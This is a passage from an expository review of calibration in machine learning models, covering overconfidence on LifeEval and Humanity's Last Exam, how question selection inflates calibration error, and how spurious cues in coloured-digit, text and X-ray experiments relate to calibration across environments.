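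Life tables from the US Social Security Administration supply the true probability. For a guess of k years and a radius of r, it is

p = Σ S_i·q_i, summed over all ages i from k − r to k + r

Here q_i is the chance that a person of that sex who reaches age i dies at that age. S_i is the chance of surviving from the given age a to age i, which is the product (1 − q_a)·(1 − q_a+1)·…·(1 − q_i−1). The model's accuracy on the question is p itself, instead of the 1 or 0 that an ordinary test would record. Luck therefore doesn't affect the score, which removes the artifact that Merkle described.

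The best possible guesses would succeed 56.8 percent of the time on average. Every model except the smallest came within four points of that, so the models differed much more in their confidence than in their guesses. At a radius of one year, their stated confidence averaged 34.2 percent, while the true probability was 9.6 percent. At 20 years, the figures were 80.5 and 92.0 percent. The true probability rose by 82 points between the two radii, but confidence rose by only 46.

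Most of this insensitivity came from the six chat models. The other five were reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering.

| LifeEval average | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Mean confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| ECE | .037 | .150 |
| Hard-easy slope | .168 | .732 |
| Correlation of confidence with true probability | .94 | .48 |

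The hard-easy slope measures how fast overconfidence grows as questions get harder. It is 0 if confidence fully follows difficulty and 1 if confidence ignores it. When the best achievable probability falls by 10 points, overconfidence rises by about 1.7 points in the reasoning models and 7.3 points in the chat models. Claude Haiku 3, with a slope of .996, stated an average confidence of about 80 percent and hardly adjusted it for difficulty.

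The life tables are public, so some models may have memorized them. Michael and colleagues had another model check the written reasoning for signs of this. Among the five reasoning models, it found strong evidence in about 71 percent of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in half of those from GPT-o3, and in almost none from Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. On responses with no sign of the tables, the two Claude models had slopes of .177 and .264, compared with .598 for GPT-4o and .768 for DeepSeek-V3. Memorization therefore does not explain all of the reasoning models' advantage. However, the comparison is not a controlled test of reasoning, because the two groups of models also differ in size, age and developer.

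LifeEval's hard questions can be recognized as hard from the radius and the age in the prompt, whereas the misleading city pairs looked like any other pair to the students in Konstanz. The overconfidence on LifeEval is therefore a tracking error.

### Questions that earlier models failed

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of the same name, with 2,500 questions at the limits of academic knowledge. One asks how many paired tendons a certain small bone in hummingbirds supports. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions, competing for $500,000 in prizes. Several leading models tried each question first. A free-response question went forward only if the models failed it, and a multiple-choice question only if they did worse on average than random guessing. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed this filter, and human reviewers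 chose the final set from those.

The test therefore resembles the selected questions in the city experiment, except that its filter was much stricter and removed nearly every question the models got right. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that low scores are partly a result of the design. High calibration errors are too, because the filter lowers accuracy without changing the models' confidence on the remaining questions.

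The shift effect can be large even for a perfectly calibrated model. Suppose a model's confidence t on each submitted question equals its true chance of being right, and these chances are spread evenly between 50 and 100 percent. The model is then right on 75 percent of the submissions. If a filter keeps only the questions it gets wrong, its mean confidence on them is the average of t(1 − t) over all submissions divided by the average of 1 − t, which is .167/.25, or 67 percent. Its accuracy on the filtered set is zero, so it is overconfident there by 67 points, all due to the shift effect.

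The formula also implies that a calibrated model's mean confidence on its failures can never exceed its accuracy on all submissions, because it seldom gets wrong the questions on which it is very sure. In early 2025 GPT-4o scored 2.7 percent on the test with a calibration error of 89, so its average stated confidence was roughly 80 to 90 percent. For selection alone to produce this, GPT-4o would have had to answer at least that share of all submissions correctly. The filtering models together solved only about 81 percent of submissions. Selection can thus explain a large part of GPT-4o's error but probably not all of it. Measuring how much it explains would require GPT-4o's confidence on the questions that the filter removed.

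### Calibration errors from 2025 to 2026

Phan and colleagues measure calibration error as a root mean square. They square the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group of answers, average the squares and take the root. Large gaps count for more than in ECE, so the result is never smaller than ECE for the same groups. The eight models in their paper had errors between 73 and 89 percent. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, published later in 2025, also puts most models above 70 percent. It cautions against treating the error as a measure of invented answers, since a model that was always wrong and always stated 0 percent confidence would have no calibration error.

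More recent models do better. Wikipedia's article *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces standings that Scale AI, a co-developer of the test, published in February 2026. The last column of the table is 100 minus each model's accuracy, which is the error the model would have had if it had stated 100 percent confidence every time.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if it always stated 100% |
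|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (early 2025) | 2.7% | 89 | 97 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (early 2025) | 4.6% | 88 | 95 |
| o1 (early 2025) | 8.0% | 83 | 92 |
| Kimi K2.5 (February 2026) | 24.4% | 67 | 76 |
| GPT-5 Pro (February 2026) | 31.6% | 49 | 68 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 34.4% | 46 | 66 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 45.9% | 50 | 54 |

Gemini's error fell from 88 to 50 between the two versions, but nearly all of that improvement came from getting more answers right. Gemini 3.1 Pro was still only 4 points better than a model that is always certain. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Pro were about 20 points better than such a model, so they must have lowered their confidence on many of the questions they got wrong.

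Gemini 4 Argon, a newer model, scores 53.2 percent on a version of the test called Diamond, where Scale Labs lists a top score of 60.6 percent. These scores don't measure calibration. A model that matched the top score while always stating 100 percent confidence would have a calibration error of only about 39 percentage points, so a lower calibration error than in 2025 would be weak evidence of better judgment.

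An earlier ranking shows that selection cannot be the only influence. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) ranked 33 models in August 2025, and 26 of them had calibration errors above 70. Two models with about 20 percent accuracy had errors of 34 and 39, while another with 22 percent accuracy had an error of 72. All three faced the same selected questions and did about equally well on them, so the difference must come from how they state their confidence.

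Errors in the answer key also cause some of the apparent overconfidence. A filter that keeps questions when models' answers differ from the key will raise the share of questions whose key is wrong. If 3 percent of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong key and the models never matched it, those attempts would make up 16 percent of the 13,000 that passed. Reviewers can catch some of these errors, but evidently not all. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 physics questions from the test had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible.

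In *HLE-Verified* (2026), correcting the faulty items raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on them from 19 to 49 percent and cut its calibration error on them from 74 to 45. Its calibration error over the whole test fell from 56 to 49. Some of the model's confident answers had been right but were marked wrong under the old answer key.

### How much selection changes accuracy

None of these results compares selected and unselected questions from the same source. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) comes closer, but only for accuracy. Professional linguists wrote sentences in 30 languages, with and without grammatical errors, and models judged whether each one contained an error. A sentence qualified for the test only if at least two of five models misjudged it. Burkert and colleagues then picked the 100 hardest qualifying sentences in each language.

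Answers were scored with the Matthews correlation, which is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect judgments. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored .36 on the selected sentences and .94 on 541 unselected ones, which correspond to about 68 and 97 percent correct. GPT-5.4 scored −.16, worse than chance, on the selected sentences and .68 on the unselected ones. Neither model was among the five that did the filtering, although both helped to break ties. Questions that one set of models gets wrong therefore tend to be hard for other models too, including stronger ones.

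Burkert and colleagues suggest that models learn to accept many of the selected errors as normal because native speakers often make them, so the training text contains plenty of them. If so, the filter picked out sentences for which being common in written text, usually a good cue that a sentence is correct, is misleading.

M-GATE collected only "Yes" or "No" answers and did not measure confidence, so it cannot show whether the models were less sure about the selected sentences. At most one of the five filtering models had misjudged each "unselected" sentence, so these sentences were easier than the linguists' sentences as a whole. This makes the accuracy gap larger than it would be if the selected sentences were compared with a random sample of the linguists' sentences.

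### Confidence when the difficulty is obvious

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, did ask for confidence, and they included models up to Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their benchmark, ConfidenceBench, has 200 private questions with four options each. A quarter are spatial puzzles, a quarter are calculations, and a quarter ask for a particular word in a well-known book. The rest are practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. One researcher wrote all the questions by hand, and the paper describes no step that removed questions models could answer.

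The main measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower scores are better, and guessing at random while stating 25 percent gives .1875.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | .103 | .069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | .103 | .086 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | .105 | .053 |
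| GPT-5 (standard setting) | 76.6% | .117 | .067 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | .251 | .169 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | .367 | .344 |

Five of the 15 models scored worse than the guessing baseline. The human figures come from a single volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question, so they are a rough point of reference at best. The Brier score measures discrimination as well as calibration, and the volunteer was better calibrated than any of the models by ECE.

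The gap between confidence and accuracy depended on the type of question. Nearly all models were accurate and well calibrated on the calculations. The stronger models were underconfident on the unknowable questions, which looked hardest. They gave about 25 percent confidence but were right more often, presumably because some options were more plausible than others. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was also slightly underconfident on these questions, but it was severely overconfident on the spatial puzzles and the word questions. It gave most of its answers either about 25 percent confidence or more than 80 percent.

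This is the reverse of the usual hard-easy effect, probably because the difficulty was obvious. Nobody expects a model to know the colour of a kiosk, and the prompt stated that 25 percent means guessing. A spatial puzzle has no such obvious sign that the model has misunderstood it. LifeEval shows that obvious difficulty isn't always enough to keep confidence low, since the chat models stated high numbers even for a radius of one year, although its prompt did not suggest a number for a guess.

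Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question in ConfidenceBench. On Humanity's Last Exam, it was almost certainly overconfident, with a calibration error of 46 and 34 percent accuracy. The two tests differ in subject, difficulty and error measure, so this contrast alone does not prove that the selection of questions is responsible.

### Selection, regression or high numbers

Michael and colleagues favour regression toward the mean as the explanation of the hard-easy effect. They regard confidence as a noisy signal of accuracy, which responds less to difficulty than accuracy does. LifeEval shows that the noise must affect the model's estimate of how hard the question is. Random error in the stated number would not produce the effect, because errors that are as often too high as too low leave average confidence at each level of difficulty almost unchanged.

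A judge with only a rough idea of difficulty does well to stay near its usual success rate m. If t is the true probability of being right, its average confidence will be

m + λ·(t − m)

where λ, between 0 and 1, is its sensitivity to difficulty. Such a judge is overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, but its errors cancel if the questions average out at m.

Regression explains the reasoning models' results well. Their averages and slope imply that their overconfidence disappears on questions where the best possible guess succeeds about 53 percent of the time, which is close to the task average of 57 percent. For chat models the same calculation gives about 76 percent, so their confidence was pulled towards a value well above what is typical of LifeEval. Regression accounts for the chat models' slope but not for their average overconfidence of nearly 14 points.

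Those points suggest a general tendency to state high numbers. Michael and colleagues mention one possible source: human raters during post-training may prefer answers that sound sure. But a simple upward bias does not fit the easy questions. On SAT-EN, the models were right 94 percent of the time, while their stated confidence averaged 82 percent. A tendency to state a confidence in the eighties or low nineties fits better, because mean confidence on the four sets of trivia and exam questions stayed between 82 and 92 percent while accuracy ranged from 59 to 96 percent. This is close to regression with a very low λ and a high m, so the two explanations overlap.

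Both patterns can appear without selecting questions that models get wrong, since LifeEval has no selected questions and the logic puzzles were not chosen on that basis. Selection does affect the size of the error. A calibration error of 80 on questions that models failed does not show how overconfident a model will be on questions from ordinary users, where the error is probably far lower.

### An experiment that would separate them

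A cleaner test needs a pool of questions defined by a rule, so that no author has chosen them. For example, the pool could contain every pair of towns within each country, with the question of which has more inhabitants. The experiment would have four steps:

1. Draw pairs at random from countries that models know well and from countries they know poorly.
2. Let a group of models answer further pairs from the well-known countries, and keep enough of their failures to bring accuracy on this selected set down to the level of the poorly known countries.
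3. Ask all the models, including some that took no part in the filtering, for fresh answers to all three sets, with a probability for each.
4. Compare confidence on the two hard sets, which now differ in how they became hard but not in accuracy.

The fresh answers matter because some failures in the second step are bad luck and would make the selected set look harder than it is. With invented figures, the explanations predict the following levels of confidence:

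| | Random, well-known countries (85% right) | Random, poorly known countries (65% right) | Selected, well-known countries (65% right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence follows the cues, and selection misleads it | 85% | 65% | 80% |
| Confidence regresses halfway to an average of 75% | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| The model states about 90% whatever the question | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Real models would probably show a mixture. The first two columns would show how closely confidence follows difficulty when nobody has selected the questions. The gap between the last two columns would measure what selection adds at equal difficulty. Juslin and colleagues made a similar comparison for people by matching studies on difficulty.

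Existing studies each lack part of this design. Michael and colleagues measured confidence but had no selected set from the same pool, and Humanity's Last Exam measures confidence on selected questions but has no random ones. M-GATE would be the easiest to extend. Its linguists wrote more valid sentences than the test needed, so Burkert and colleagues could draw a random sample from all of them and ask for a probability along with each "Yes" or "No".

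## Coloured digits: a cue that reverses after training

Selected questions mislead a judge because someone has picked cases in which a good cue fails. An experimenter can instead draw cases fairly and change the cue itself. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) did this with pictures of handwritten digits. They set every probability, so readers can calculate the effect of the change exactly.

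### The test

The pictures come from MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale handwritten digits, and the task is to say whether a digit is low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9). Arjovsky and colleagues first flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so even perfect digit recognition would match the label only 75 percent of the time. They then assigned red to one label and green to the other, and coloured the pictures so that colour matched label on 90 percent of one training set, 80 percent of the other, and only 10 percent of the test set. A model that relied on colour alone would therefore be wrong on 90 percent of the test pictures.

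Machine learning researchers call each such source of data an environment. A digit's shape predicts its label equally well in all three environments. Colour is a spurious cue, and its reversal is a case of concept shift.

Colour is the better cue in both training sets, so a model trained in the standard way, by minimizing errors on the combined training data, will rely on it. Small neural networks trained this way got 87.4 percent right in training and 17.1 percent at test. Networks that saw the same digits in grey scored about 73 percent on both.

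Ordinary photographs contain similar cues. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes a common image network trained to tell land birds from water birds, using data in which most birds appear against the expected background. On new pictures, the network recognized about 97 percent of land birds on land and 96 percent of water birds on water, but only 57 percent of water birds on land and 36 percent of land birds on water.

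### Two cues

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, replaced each picture with two features: the label its shape suggests and the label its colour suggests. The labels "low" and "high" are equally common, and whether the shape is misleading is independent of whether the colour is. If the two training sets are equally large, colour indicates the correct label for 85 percent of the combined data.

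The two cues either agree or conflict. When they agree, the probability that they are right is

(.75 × .85) / (.75 × .85 + .25 × .15) = .6375/.675 = .944

When they conflict, the probability that colour is right is

(.25 × .85) / (.25 × .85 + .75 × .15) = .2125/.325 = .654

The best classifier for the combined data therefore always follows colour, with 94.4 percent confidence when shape agrees and 65.4 percent when it conflicts. The cues agree on 67.5 percent of the training pictures, so its mean confidence is .675 × .944 + .325 × .654, or 85 percent, which matches its accuracy. The table shows how it performs in each environment.

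| | Training, colour right 90% | Training, colour right 80% | Both training sets combined | Test, colour right 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cues agree on | 70% | 65% | 67.5% | 30% |
| Right when it states 94.4% | 96.4% | 92.3% | 94.4% | 25.0% |
| Right when it states 65.4% | 75.0% | 57.1% | 65.4% | 3.6% |
| Mean confidence | 85.7% | 84.3% | 85.0% | 74.1% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 80% | 85% | 10% |
| Overconfidence | −4.3 points | 4.3 points | 0 | 64.1 points |

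The classifier is overconfident by 64 points at test. Its confidence for each cue pattern exactly equals that pattern's validity in training, so the tracking error is zero and the shift effect accounts for all 64 points. Mean confidence falls by 11 points because the cues conflict more often at test, but accuracy falls by 75.

Discrimination is the same in every column, with an AUC of .75, because shape agrees with colour on three quarters of the pictures where colour is right and on one quarter of those where it is wrong. An evaluator who checked only the AUC would not notice a problem, even at test.

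A classifier that uses only shape assigns 75 percent confidence to its prediction for every picture and is right 75 percent of the time in every environment. It is 10 points less accurate in training than the classifier that follows colour, but 65 points more accurate at test. Its Brier score at test is .19, compared with .49 for the colour classifier. Always predicting 50 percent would score .25.

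### The warning in the training data

The table also shows that the classifier is already miscalibrated on each training set. It is perfectly calibrated on the two sets combined, but about 4 points underconfident on the first and 4 points overconfident on the second. These errors are largest when the cues conflict. The classifier's confidence is then 65.4 percent, but it is right 75 percent of the time on the first set and 57 percent on the second.

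These small errors and the large one at test lie on a straight line. If colour is right with probability v, the classifier's overconfidence is

.727 − .855·v

This is zero at v = .85, the average of the training sets, and grows by 8.5 points for every 10-point drop in v. We can calculate the slope of the line from the training data, but not how far v will fall in deployment.

An evaluator needs enough data to detect the gap between confidence and accuracy in each environment. With 100 labelled pictures from each, random sampling gives measured accuracy a standard deviation of 3 or 4 points, about as large as the gap. With 1,000 pictures, the standard deviation is about 1 point. The evaluator also has to measure each environment separately, because the two gaps have opposite signs and cancel in the combined data.

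### Calibration in every environment

Wald, Feder and colleagues turned this into a general criterion in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (2021). Their example is a model that gives each patient in a group a 90 percent probability of being ill. If 85 percent of such patients are ill in one hospital and 95 percent in another, the features behind the prediction probably relate to illness differently in the two hospitals. If 90 percent are ill in both, the model may be relying on features whose relationship to illness is stable.

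Let f(X) be the stated probability of one of the two labels, say "high", and let Y be 1 if that label is correct and 0 if not. Wald and colleagues call a classifier invariant if

E[Y | f(X) = α, environment i] = E[Y | f(X) = α, environment j]

for every score α that occurs in both environments. Each score then carries the same meaning everywhere. Calibration in every environment is slightly stricter, since the common value must also equal α.

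Their Lemma 1 connects calibration and invariance. A classifier that is calibrated in all training environments is also invariant across them, which follows directly from the definitions. Conversely, an invariant classifier's scores can be relabelled so that it is calibrated in every training environment, without raising its mean squared error in any of them. The best relabelling in each environment replaces every score with the actual share of positive cases at that score. Invariance means that this share is the same in every training environment, so one relabelling works for all of them. The classifier that follows colour can't be repaired this way, because its score of 65.4 percent would have to become 75 percent in one training set and 57 percent in the other.

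A classifier can be calibrated in every environment and still be useless. One that gives every coloured digit a 50 percent chance of being "high" is calibrated, because half the labels in each environment are "high". In the version with two features, the only other classifier calibrated in every environment is the one that uses only shape. Wald and colleagues therefore require accuracy as well as calibration, which favours the shape classifier.

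A classifier calibrated at both v = .9 and v = .8 is also calibrated here after the reversal to v = .1, because only v differs between the environments. For each score, the gap between the score and the share of positive cases at that score, multiplied by how often the score occurs, is a linear function of v. Calibration in both training sets makes this function zero at two values of v, so it is zero at every value, including .1.

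### Theorem 1

Real data can change in many ways at once, and more environments are then needed. Theorem 1 of Wald and colleagues gives the number needed for a simple family of problems. The label is positive with a fixed probability, and the features follow normal distributions given the label. Some features have the same distribution in every environment, while d others are spurious, with means and covariances that differ between environments. The classifier is linear, meaning it sums the features using fixed weights and converts the sum to a probability.

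The theorem applies when such a classifier is calibrated in more than 2d training environments and those environments are in "general position", a condition that rules out only coincidental arrangements. The classifier's weights on all the spurious features are then zero, so it also stays calibrated in any new environment of the same family.

The proof starts from the weighted sum. Given the label, the sum is also normally distributed, so the log odds of a positive label rise in a straight line with it. The slope of that line depends on how far apart the two labels are on average, relative to the variance. Calibration requires the same odds at the same score everywhere, so this ratio must have the same value t in every environment i:

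(w_n·μ_n + w_s·μ_i) / (w_nᵀΣ_n w_n + w_sᵀΣ_i w_s) = t

Here w_n and w_s are the weights on the stable and the spurious features. The μ's are the features' means for a positive label, which have the opposite sign for a negative label, and the Σ's are their covariances. If w_s is zero, nothing in the equation depends on i and it holds automatically. Otherwise, each new environment adds an equation that the same w_s has to satisfy.

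With a single spurious feature and the weights rescaled so that t = 1, the equations become

σ_i²·w² − μ_i·w = c

where c depends only on the stable features. Two environments can both satisfy this with a nonzero weight, w = (μ_1 − μ_2)/(σ_1² − σ_2²). A third will fit the same weight only by coincidence. That is why one spurious feature calls for three environments.

As before, a classifier with all its weights at zero also satisfies the theorem. A second theorem rules out this solution for a related problem, in which the model predicts a quantity whose average differs between environments. A constant prediction can't be calibrated there, and the model has to put the correct weights on the stable causes.

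Nobody achieves exact calibration with finite data. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift*, extend the equivalence to approximate versions. If their measure of squared calibration error across the environments is α, relabelling the scores can lower the mean squared error in any of those environments by at most 2√α. The square root makes this guarantee weak for moderate errors, and even an α of .0001 still allows an improvement of .02. The guarantee also covers only the environments used to calculate α.

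### Why every score has to be checked

Arjovsky and colleagues had already tried to find features for which the same classifier is the best possible in every environment. Finding such features directly is too hard, so they used a shortcut. They multiplied all of a model's scores by a common factor and measured how quickly the loss in each environment changed as the factor moved away from 1. Training then penalized the model if scaling its scores up or down would have reduced the loss in any environment. On the coloured digits, this raised test accuracy from 17.1 to 66.9 percent, though training accuracy fell from 87.4 to 70.8 percent.

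Kamath and colleagues found an example in which the shortcut makes things worse. Shape is right 90 percent of the time in both training sets, while colour is right 80 percent of the time in the first and 75 percent in the second. The shortcut selects a classifier that follows shape but whose confidence depends partly on colour. Its confidence is 97.8 percent when the cues agree and 64.7 percent when they conflict. The correct confidences are 97.3 and 69.2 percent in the first training set, and 96.4 and 75.0 percent in the second. The classifier is overconfident when the cues agree and underconfident when they conflict. These errors cancel when all scores are stretched together, but checking each score separately would reveal both.

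If colour then predicts the correct label only 10 percent of the time at test, the classifier's answers don't change, because it follows shape, and it is still right 90 percent of the time. But its confidence no longer matches its accuracy. When shape and colour agree, its confidence is 97.8 percent, though it is right only half the time. When they conflict, its confidence drops to 64.7 percent, though it is right on almost 99 percent of the pictures. Its mean confidence is about 71 percent, which is further from the actual accuracy than the 77 percent given by the classifier from standard training.

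### The experiments of 2021

Wald and colleagues trained 300 neural networks on coloured digits, 100 each with standard training, the shortcut of Arjovsky and colleagues, and their own method. Across the networks, expected calibration error on fresh data from the training environments had a correlation of −.92 with accuracy in the test environment. The shortcut's penalty, measured on the same data, had a correlation of only −.59 with test accuracy.

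Wald and colleagues also compared ways of choosing one of the 300 networks. The network with the fewest errors on fresh data from the training environments scored 85.4 percent on that data and 11.0 percent at test, close to the 85 and 10 percent in the worked example. Among networks that met a minimum training accuracy, the one with the lowest calibration error scored 65.0 percent at test when the minimum was below 75 percent. Test accuracy dropped sharply when the minimum was higher. A practitioner who doesn't know how much of the training accuracy comes from spurious cues has no obvious way to set this minimum.

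The correlation is also weaker evidence than it seems that the networks had learned shape. A network that always gave 50 percent confidence would fit the correlation well without having learned anything, because it would have no calibration error and would get about half the test pictures right, far more than a network that followed colour.

Their own training method adds a penalty for miscalibration in each environment. For m examples it is

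(1/m²) Σ (c_i − f_i)·(c_j − f_j)·k(f_i, f_j), summed over all pairs i and j

where f is the network's confidence, c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and k is large only when the two confidences are similar. If the network is usually too sure of itself at around 80 percent, most pairs of answers near that level contribute a positive product. In the limit of unlimited data, the penalty is zero only for a calibrated network.

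Wald and colleagues then moved to more realistic data. They classified land use from satellite images, measuring accuracy in the worst region, and detected tumours on tissue slides from a hospital that had supplied no training data. Besides the penalty, they tried two ways of adjusting a trained model's scores. One fitted a single adjustment to the pooled data, and the other chose the adjustment that did best in the worst training environment.

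| Accuracy at test | Standard training | Pooled adjustment | Worst-case adjustment | Calibration penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 32.6% | 33.1% | 37.2% | 44.2% |
| Tissue slides | 66.7% | 71.2% | 71.2% | 75.8% |

Treating the environments separately clearly helped on the satellite images. On the tissue slides, the pooled and worst-case adjustments did equally well, so the gain there cannot come from calibration in each hospital. The adjustments only move some slides across the 50 percent line and cannot change the order in which a model ranks them.

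The further gain from the penalty is harder to interpret. To apply it, Wald and colleagues retrained the top layers of each model on additional data from the training hospitals, but their main comparison does not include a model retrained on the same data without the penalty. Results on the tissue slides also varied widely between the four runs, with a standard deviation of 14.4 points for standard training and 4.9 with the penalty. In a third task, predicting wealth from satellite images, the worst-case adjustment made almost no difference to a model with standard training. Wald and colleagues regard their theorems as motivation for the method, not a full justification.

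### Reversed cues in text

Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, repeated the coloured-digit test with words. They inserted a word into texts so that it matched the label 70 percent of the time in one training environment, 90 percent in the other, and never at test. With standard training, a classifier that sorted book reviews into helpful and unhelpful fell to 12 percent accuracy at test, and one that sorted film plots into thrillers and romances fell to 15 percent. Training with the penalty of Arjovsky and colleagues raised these figures to 67 and 73 percent.

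They also created spurious cues through a hidden common cause and through biased selection of the texts. Across the nine combinations of cue and dataset, the penalty improved test accuracy by 7 to 58 points and lowered training accuracy by 2 to 12 points. The benefit depended on a difference between the training environments, so the penalty did not help when the inserted word was equally reliable in both.

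Gender, a cue that occurs naturally in biographies, gave similar results. Grunenwald and colleagues selected texts so that a person's gender matched the typical gender of their profession 99 percent of the time in one training environment, 80 percent in the other, and never at test. Over ten pairs of professions, test accuracy averaged 43 percent with standard training and 79 percent with the penalty. Models relied on gender most when the professions were otherwise hard to tell apart. With standard training, accuracy was 28 percent for the five most similar pairs and 58 percent for the five least similar. Even with the penalty, accuracy on attorneys and paralegals was 47 percent, slightly worse than chance.

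These experiments support the requirement that the training environments differ, but they measure accuracy, not calibration. They also train only a linear layer on top of a small, fixed language model, so a fully trained large model might behave differently.

Larger models can avoid some traps because they have better cues. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tests whether models can tell if one sentence follows from another. The second sentence often follows when it appears word for word inside the first, but "If the doctor slept, the lawyer left" does not imply that the doctor slept. Two models with fewer than a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) got 16 to 21 percent of such traps right, and their calibration error on the whole test rose to about .18. Models with at least 3 billion parameters scored 89 to 94 percent on the whole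 test, with calibration errors of .025 to .087.

Making models larger did not help in an experiment where no better cue was available. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, invented 20,000 people and varied how often a person's surname determined facts such as their city of birth. They trained language models of 100 million to a billion parameters on some of these people and tried to detect false answers from signals such as the models' confidence. Detection worked fairly well when surnames were uninformative, but poorly when they determined the facts 90 percent of the time. Training the models to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar people also worked less well at every model size when surnames were more predictive.

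This is not necessarily miscalibration. If a surname is right for 90 percent of strangers too, a model that relies on surnames should be about 90 percent confident. Its confident errors, like many of those in Konstanz, are the cases in which a good cue fails. But its discrimination suffers, because it has no way to tell these exceptions from the other cases.

Wang and colleagues also tested GPT-5 and other large models on factual questions. They roughly measured how strongly each question was associated with an answer by the share of Wikipedia articles that mention both the things named in the question and those named in the answer. The stronger the association, the more confident the models were and the more consistently they repeated an answer, even when it was wrong. Association is often a good cue to the truth, so we can't tell from this result how much of the confidence was justified.

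### Calibrating the wrong groups

Calibrating a model in every group removes its reliance on a spurious cue only if the cue's validity differs between the groups, as it does in those Wald and colleagues use. If the cue itself defines the groups, calibrating the model in each one makes it rely on the cue more.

*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (Kina and Petersen, 2026) demonstrates this with chest X-rays. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, so a model can detect the condition from the drain. Suppose that in the training data, 75 percent of patients with a drain have a collapsed lung, but only 25 percent of those without one do. A model calibrated within each group must give average probabilities of 75 percent and 25 percent, so its scores depend on the spurious cue. If half of each group has a collapsed lung at test time, the model overestimates the probability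 of the condition in patients with drains and underestimates it in the others.

Kina and Petersen propose recalculating every score as if the condition were equally common in both groups. For a patient with a drain and a score of 90 percent, the odds are 9 to 1. Dividing by the odds of the condition among patients with drains, 3 to 1, gives odds of 3 to 1, or 75 percent. This is the correction for label shift, applied to each group separately.

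They tested it on pictures in which the drain was misleading, because the sick patients had no drain and the healthy patients had one. With standard training, a network's AUC was .23, so it usually ranked the healthy patients as more likely to be ill. After the correction, its AUC was .73. On pictures where the drain matched the diagnosis, the AUC fell from .995 to .73. The network had therefore learned some real signs of a collapsed lung, but the drain had outweighed them. However, the test set contained only 100 pictures, and the method requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain.

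### Finding environments that differ

All these methods need environments or groups that expose the spurious cue. *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (2025) points out that this is circular, because researchers have to know which cues are spurious to choose environments that reveal them. In the coloured-digit test, the experimenters exposed colour as the spurious cue by making it 10 points more reliable in one training set than in the other. If colour had been right 85 percent of the time in both, the classifier that follows colour would have been perfectly calibrated in each and just as wrong at test.

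The argument of Wald and colleagues also assumes that the environment affects the label only through the observed features. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026) describes a case where this fails, in which hospitals use different criteria for the same diagnosis. Identical scans then receive different labels, and a model that relies entirely on real signs of disease will be miscalibrated in at least one hospital. Poor calibration across environments is therefore a reason to investigate, and it doesn't prove that a cue is spurious. (Changes between real hospitals have a case of their own below.)

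Ordinary testing is no substitute for testing with the cue reversed, because it tends to favour models that rely on spurious cues. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) study linear models trained with a penalty on large weights. They prove that at the penalty strength with the lowest error on ordinary test data, the model relies on the spurious feature, even though that feature adds no information once the real ones are known. In the coloured-digit test, colour does add information, so ordinary testing favours relying on it more strongly.

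When a cue is very reliable in training, there may be too few exceptions for reliable checks. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared several corrections for spurious cues in images when exceptions were scarce. Many of the methods needed labels marking which pictures contained the cue, and the scarcity made choosing between models unreliable. If a cue matches the label 99 percent of the time, a validation set of 1,000 pictures contains about ten exceptions, so one picture changes the measured accuracy on them by about 10 percentage points.

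## Corrupted photographs: a cue that becomes harder to read

In the coloured-digit test, colour stayed visible but its relationship to the label changed. When a photograph of a cat is blurred, whiskers still indicate a cat but are harder to make out, so a network that relies on them makes more mistakes. Blur may also weaken the evidence for whatever answer the network gives, which lowers its confidence. If confidence falls as much as accuracy, the network stays calibrated rather than becoming overconfident.

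Corruption can be so severe that a photograph's label no longer describes anything visible in it. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out the strongest level of a standard set of corrupted photographs because the damage often hides the object. If noise completely hides a cat, nobody can recognize it, but a calibrated judge would still report confidence that matches the chance of guessing correctly.

### Sixteen corruptions at five strengths

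Most later work starts from a comparison that Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) made in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They trained networks on clean photographs from the standard collections CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet (1,000 classes), then tested them on copies with 16 types of corruption, such as blur and noise, each at five strengths.

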